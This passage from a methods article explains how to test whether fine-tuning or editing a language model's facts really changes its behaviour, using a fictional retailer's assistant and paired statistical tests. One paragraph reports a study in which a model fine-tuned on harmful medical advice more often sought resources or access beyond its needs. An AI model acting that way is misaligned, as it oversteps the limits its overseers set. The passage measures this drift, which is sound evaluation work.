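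Schulz had identical copies of the small model Qwen3-0.6B play a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward when it answered "B, then A" and rarely otherwise. The other, a yoked control, received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new version of the game with different answer words. Only their weights carried over, because the prompt was new and Schulz had reset the optimiser.

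The copies with control learned faster in all eight pairs. On average, their expected reward on the new task rose 4.0 percentage points more than their twins' did. The effect also appeared with eight other starting models and with a model nearly three times as large.

The yoked copies might have been slow because uninformative rewards had damaged them. To check this, Schulz trained reference copies that received no rewards from the game. The yoked copies improved by 0.6 points more than these, and the copies with control by 3.8 points more. Most of the difference was therefore a benefit of control.

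However, although the rewards were matched, the copies with control practised the rewarded answer far more than their twins, giving it in 4,039 of 4,096 plays compared with 634. Other copies trained on the controlling copies' answers, without the individual rewards, gained 3.4 points over the reference copies, so practice could account for most of the effect.

A second experiment fixed the answers in advance. Both copies in each pair trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, but one copy's rewards always followed "B, then A", while the other's followed answers chosen at random. The first copy again learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.7 points. A difference in the practised answers therefore can't explain the benefit, but consistent rewards also push the weights repeatedly in one direction, which random rewards do not.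 Schulz leaves open whether the benefit needs rewards that depend on the answers or only consistent training.

A test of current answers could miss this effect, or even rank the slower learner higher. In the first experiment, the new task had four possible target answers. On two of them, the copies with control started 2.4 and 0.9 points behind their twins, but after four training steps they led by 9.7 and 12.2 points. In a simplified mathematical model of each copy, the advantage came from how strongly a training step moved the copy's answers, not from its starting answers.

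The evidence for a hidden effect comes from the first experiment, where the copies had been trained on different answers. In the second, where they had been trained on the same answers, the copies that learned faster also started 2.9 points ahead on the new task, and that lead could itself have sped up their learning. Both experiments used small models and artificial games, so the size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown. To measure it there, researchers would need to give two updated models the same short further training and compare how quickly they learn.

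## A test procedure, worked through with numbers

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant on a language model, and 400 facts about its products have changed. Kettle repairs, for example, have moved from a workshop in Bristol to one in Cardiff. The company fine-tunes the model on documents stating the new facts and needs to determine whether this has changed the assistant's behaviour. The company and its figures are fictional, but researchers have used each of the controls below.

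### State the claim and the smallest effect that matters

To be testable, the claim that the update worked has to specify a behaviour, a comparison and the smallest effect worth having. In this example, the company tests whether training the assistant on the new facts makes more of its replies to customers correct than the same amount of training on other material would. The company decides that an effect below 5 percentage points, or 20 replies in 400, would not justify the cost. It sets this threshold before seeing any results, so that they can't influence the choice.

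The main test uses one customer message per fact, such as a request for help with a broken kettle. A reviewer passes or fails each reply as a whole, without knowing which version of the model wrote it. A reply can pass without naming the workshop, for instance by offering a prepaid label, and can fail for reasons unrelated to the changed fact.

### Confirm that the update arrived

The company first checks that the new facts reached the model, because otherwise the rest of the test would waste money. For fine-tuning, it checks that the new answers have become more probable, and that their probability rose more than it did in a model trained on other material. For a text memory, it checks each task's log to see whether the right entry was in the prompt.

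Suppose the entry reached the prompt in only 300 of 400 tasks. The company should report the effect over all 400, along with the 75% delivery rate. Retrieval tends to fail on harder requests, so the 300 tasks alone would not be typical.

### Fix the prompts, decoding and scoring

The test should use the same prompts and settings as the assistant will in use, and should score complete answers that the model writes unaided. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, removes deliberate randomness but does not guarantee identical outputs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models on 12 combinations of graphics processor and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 setups with a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. In a smaller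 example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), processing a prompt alongside seven copies of itself changed the output from the 58th token onwards. All versions of the model should therefore run on the same hardware with the same batches.

Whether the model reasons before it answers can matter even more. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether the model would seek more resources or access than it needed. It gave acceptable answers less often than a model trained on correct advice, by 1.2 points with reasoning on and 30.4 points with reasoning off. The retailer needs to test both settings if it might shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

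The company also names its main comparison in advance. If it tested five kinds of question and reported whichever gave the best result, it would often find an apparent effect by chance. Software such as *evalci* (2026) corrects for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of five p-values by five.

### Build the comparison versions

The company compares its updated model with four others:

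- **Exact repeat:** the same model answers the same messages again.
- **Sham:** a copy of the original model trains for the same number of steps on equally long documents about products the retailer does not sell.
- **Same-fact version:** a copy trains on newly written documents that state the same 400 facts.
- **Different-fact version:** a copy trains on those newly written documents with each new answer replaced by a third one, such as Exeter for the kettle workshop.

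The replacement has to change the correct reply. Changing a 24-month warranty to 36 months, for example, would make no difference to a customer whose kettle broke after 20 months. It also helps to use a third answer instead of the old one, because a reply that names Bristol might have come from the original training, but one that names Exeter can only have come from the new documents.

Repeating exactly the same prompt shows how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed commercial models' answers about as often as asking again in the same order, with one clear exception. Without the repeats, all of that variation would have looked like an effect of the reordering.

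Other kinds of update need different shams:

| Update | Sham | Same-fact version | Different-fact version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | Random change of the same size in the same layers | Edit made from a reworded prompt | Edit towards a third answer |
| Fine-tuning | Equally long documents about something else | New documents, same facts | The same new documents, third answers |
| Replay | Unrelated text of equal length in place of the old examples | Old facts in new wording | Old questions with wrong answers |
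| Text memory | Entry of equal length and format about something else | Paraphrase of the entry | The paraphrase with the fact changed |

Another sham for weight edits shuffles the new answers among the facts. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* used this sham for 100 fine-tuning updates, and it reproduced almost all of the damage from the real updates. The damage therefore came from the fine-tuning, not the particular facts. After 1,000 edits with a method that calculates the weight change directly, the shuffled version destroyed the model, so comparing it with the real update was uninformative.

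The length of a text memory matters because even meaningless text changes a model's answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than one point on each of four benchmarks because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of up to 4.9 points, after subtracting the change expected from random sampling.

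### Include a positive control

If the test finds no effect, the company needs to know that the test could have detected one. To check, the company puts the new facts directly in the original model's prompts and repeats the same-fact and different-fact changes. Suppose that changing the fact alters 200 of the 400 outcomes and rewording it alters 20. The difference is 45 percentage points, so the company can use these tasks to detect when a model uses the facts.

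A better control also shows how small an effect the test can detect. Luo and colleagues added fact-dependent disturbances of five known sizes to a robot's movements. Their analysis detected the two largest, which produced differences of 7.2 and 8.8 points, but missed two that produced differences of about 2 points each. Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in the training data. With reasoning off, the drop in acceptable answers grew steadily, from 5 points at a 25% share to 43 points at 100%.

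### Ask about each fact in several forms

The customer messages are indirect questions. The company adds four other forms and asks the same kinds of question about old facts that the model already knows. It might find these results (% correct):

| Form | Example | Updated model | Sham | Old facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Where does the company repair kettles? | 92 | 2 | 95 |
| Reworded | Which workshop would mend my kettle? | 88 | 2 | 93 |
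| Negated | Is it true that Cardiff does not repair kettles? | 51 | 4 | 55 |
| Indirect | My kettle has stopped working. What should I do? | 61 | 60 | 78 |
| Unrelated | Where does the company repair toasters? | 90 | 91 | not applicable |

Unlike the yes-or-no version, an unfinished negated sentence such as "Kettles are not repaired in" has no single right answer, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge about their own test. The company asks the yes-or-no question about both Cardiff and Bristol and gives credit for a fact only if both answers are right, so a model that always says "yes" scores zero.

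The model scores 51% on negated questions about new facts and 55% on those about old facts, so the low score comes mostly from how it handles negation and has little to do with the update. The indirect questions show a different problem. The model gets 78% of them right for old facts, but for new facts the real update is only one point better than the sham.

### Count the changes in pairs

The company now compares each version's replies with those of the updated model, message by message:

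| Version | Outcomes changed (of 400) |
|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 4 |
| Same-fact version | 44 |
| Sham | 56 |
| Different-fact version | 60 |

Changing the facts altered 15% of the outcomes, but retraining on the same facts in other words altered 11%. The extra effect of changing the fact, its fact specificity, is therefore 4 points. To judge how certain that is, the company needs to know how far the two sets of changed outcomes overlap:

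| | Same-fact version: changed | Same-fact version: unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Different-fact version: changed** | 24 | 36 |
| **Different-fact version: unchanged** | 20 | 320 |

Only the 36 messages that changed under the different-fact version alone and the 20 that changed under the same-fact version alone affect the estimate. Their difference is 16, and 16/400 is 4 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the differences on individual questions. Each message here scores +1, −1 or 0, which gives:

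standard error = √[(36 + 20 − 16²/400) / (400 × 399)] = 0.0186, or 1.86 points

The 95% confidence interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.86, or 0.35 to 7.65 points. If the company had treated the two sets of replies as unrelated samples, the interval would have been −0.65 to 8.65. Pairing narrows the interval because some messages are unstable under any retraining, and comparing each message with itself largely cancels the effect of that instability.

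McNemar's test gives a p-value for the same data. If changing the fact made no extra difference, each of the 56 messages would be equally likely to fall in either group. Under the exact test, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 36 to 20 is then 0.044, and a common approximation gives 0.045. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, show that the exact test is too cautious and recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.033 here.

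The update's 4-point effect is small, about 9% of the 45-point effect on the same tasks when the facts were in the prompt.

### A small average can hide many changes

Comparing the real update with the sham tests whether the update's content improved replies. Replacing the real update with the sham turned 30 passes into failures and 26 failures into passes. This changed 56 of the 400 outcomes (14%), but the net benefit of the real content was (30 − 26)/400, or 1 percentage point.

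The pass rates, 61% and 60%, are nearly the same even though 14% of outcomes changed. That 14% overstates the effect of the new facts, because retraining on the same facts changed 11% of outcomes anyway. The individual changes still matter if some errors are worse than others, as sending a kettle to a closed workshop is worse than writing a clumsy sentence.

### Related questions are not independent

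The calculation so far assumes 400 independent facts, but the closure of one workshop may have changed the repair address for kettles, toasters, irons and fans. If the model learns one of these changes, it probably learns all four.

Suppose the 400 facts come in 100 groups of four, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2. Miller's formula for grouped questions multiplies the variance by 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6. The standard error rises from 1.86 to 2.36 points, and the 95% interval becomes −0.6 to 8.6. The result is no longer statistically significant, and the McNemar p-value no longer applies because it also assumes that the facts are independent.

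Asking about each fact in several ways creates the same problem. If the company had used six wordings of every customer message and treated the 2,400 replies as independent, the interval would have narrowed to between 2.5 and 5.5 points. But if all six replies about each fact agreed, the extra wordings would have added no information, and the correct interval would still be between 0.35 and 7.65 points.

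Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one on a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage. Kaplan avoids this underestimate by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. The retailer should likewise resample whole groups of related facts, and define the groups before it sees the results.

### Sampling and training add their own randomness

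Many assistants choose their words partly at random. If a model passes a task with probability x, two runs will have different outcomes with probability 2x(1 − x). If x is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, this averages one-third, so repeating the test with nothing altered would change about 133 of the 400 outcomes. The 16 extra changes from altering the facts would be hard to detect.

The solution is to average the scores of several replies to each message. In Miller's example with the same spread of difficulty, four replies per question cut the variance in half. No number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise. Doing so would give no improvement over a single random reply in this example, and it would test a setting that customers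 never see.

Whether the choice of questions should count as a source of uncertainty depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that anyone interested only in a fixed set of questions needs to measure only the randomness in the answers. The retailer may need no facts beyond these 400, but it also cares about messages its customers have yet to write, so the choice of test messages should still count.

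Fine-tuning adds another source of variation, because the order of the training examples and other random choices affect the final weights. Suppose the company repeats all the training with five random seeds, and the effect of changing the facts is 4.0, 1.5, 6.5, 3.0 and 5.0 points. The mean is still 4.0, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.4. This interval reflects the variation from retraining the model and testing it on the same messages, whereas the earlier intervals reflect the variation from testing the same model on new messages. To make a claim about both, the company would have to resample the seeds and the groups of facts together.

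### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The 1-point net benefit is not statistically significant (exact p = 0.69), but as with İşcan's adapters, that alone does not show that the benefit is negligible. In one of Luo and colleagues' robot tests, success rose from 55.6% without memory to 65.3% with it. With only 72 pairs of runs, the difference was not significant, but the data were compatible with a benefit of more than 20 points.

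To show that an effect is too small to matter, the company needs an *equivalence test*. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a standard method, which tests separately whether the effect is above the lower limit and below the upper one. In practice, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely within the limits. Each side is tested at the 5% level, which is why the interval is 90% and not 95%. With limits of ±5 points, and ignoring the grouping of facts for now, four results show the possible outcomes:

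| Result | 90% interval (points) | Different from zero? | Smaller than 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing the fact | 0.9 to 7.1 | Yes | Not shown |
| Net benefit over the sham | −2.1 to 4.1 | Not shown | Yes |
| Effect of changing the fact, with 4,000 independent facts and the same proportions | 3.0 to 5.0 | Yes | Yes, barely |
| Robot memory, 72 pairs | −7.3 to 25.8 | Not shown | Not shown |

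The company can therefore say that the net benefit is too small to matter by its own standard. With limits of ±3 points, the same data would have been inconclusive. If grouping again made the variance 1.6 times larger, the interval for the net benefit would be −2.9 to 4.9, which only just fits within the company's limits.

The company should work out how many facts it needs before it starts. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable effect as 2.8 standard errors, the size a test has an 80% chance of detecting. Here that is 5.2 points, slightly more than the 5 points the company cares about. Detecting 3 points would take about 1,200 independent facts. The number of facts needed also depends on how unstable the outcomes are. Luo and colleagues planned for same-fact replacements to change 5% of outcomes, but they changed about 13%, which made the equivalence test less able to distinguish small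 effects from none.

### Test again later

Results may get better or worse after the day of the update, so the company should repeat the test a few weeks later and after every further update.

Each retest should include the sham and the original model. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between server sessions. A retailer that tested only its updated model could mistake a change of that size for forgetting.

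### From results to conclusions

Together, these tests distinguish six situations:

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The entry is missing from the store, or the new answers became no more probable than after the sham | Not written |
| The update is detectable, but the entry does not reach the prompt or the new answer gains no probability in the task | Not read |
| The new answer gains probability in the task, but the old answer still wins | Read but outweighed |
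| The real update beats no update but is equivalent to the sham, and changing the fact has no more effect than rewording it | Form effect only |
| Direct and reworded questions succeed, but other forms do little better than after the sham, although the model handles those forms for old facts | Narrow association |
| All forms beat the sham, changing the fact changes the replies that depend on it, unrelated answers stay the same, and a retest agrees | Usable knowledge |

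The retailer's results are closest to a narrow association. The new facts clearly changed the answers to direct questions, and the model can use them in yes-or-no questions about as well as it uses old facts. Once related facts are grouped, there is only weak evidence that the new facts affect replies to customers, and any net benefit there is below 5 points. For those replies, the retailer would do better to put the relevant fact in the prompt.

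When the real update and the sham give similar results with a wide interval, the update's content may add nothing beyond the effect of its form, or it may have an effect that the test was too small to detect. İşcan credits an update's content only if the update beats both the original model and the sham, which doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

For updates to the weights, "not read" and "read but outweighed" are also hard to tell apart without experiments on the model's activations. If the new answer's probability rises only slightly, the model could be barely retrieving the fact, or a strong old answer could be suppressing it. If the real update beats the sham but changing the facts makes no difference, the documents may have helped in some other way, perhaps by teaching the assistant a better style of reply. The same pattern would appear if the sham update damaged the model,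 so the company should check that the sham-updated model still answers unrelated questions as well as the original does.
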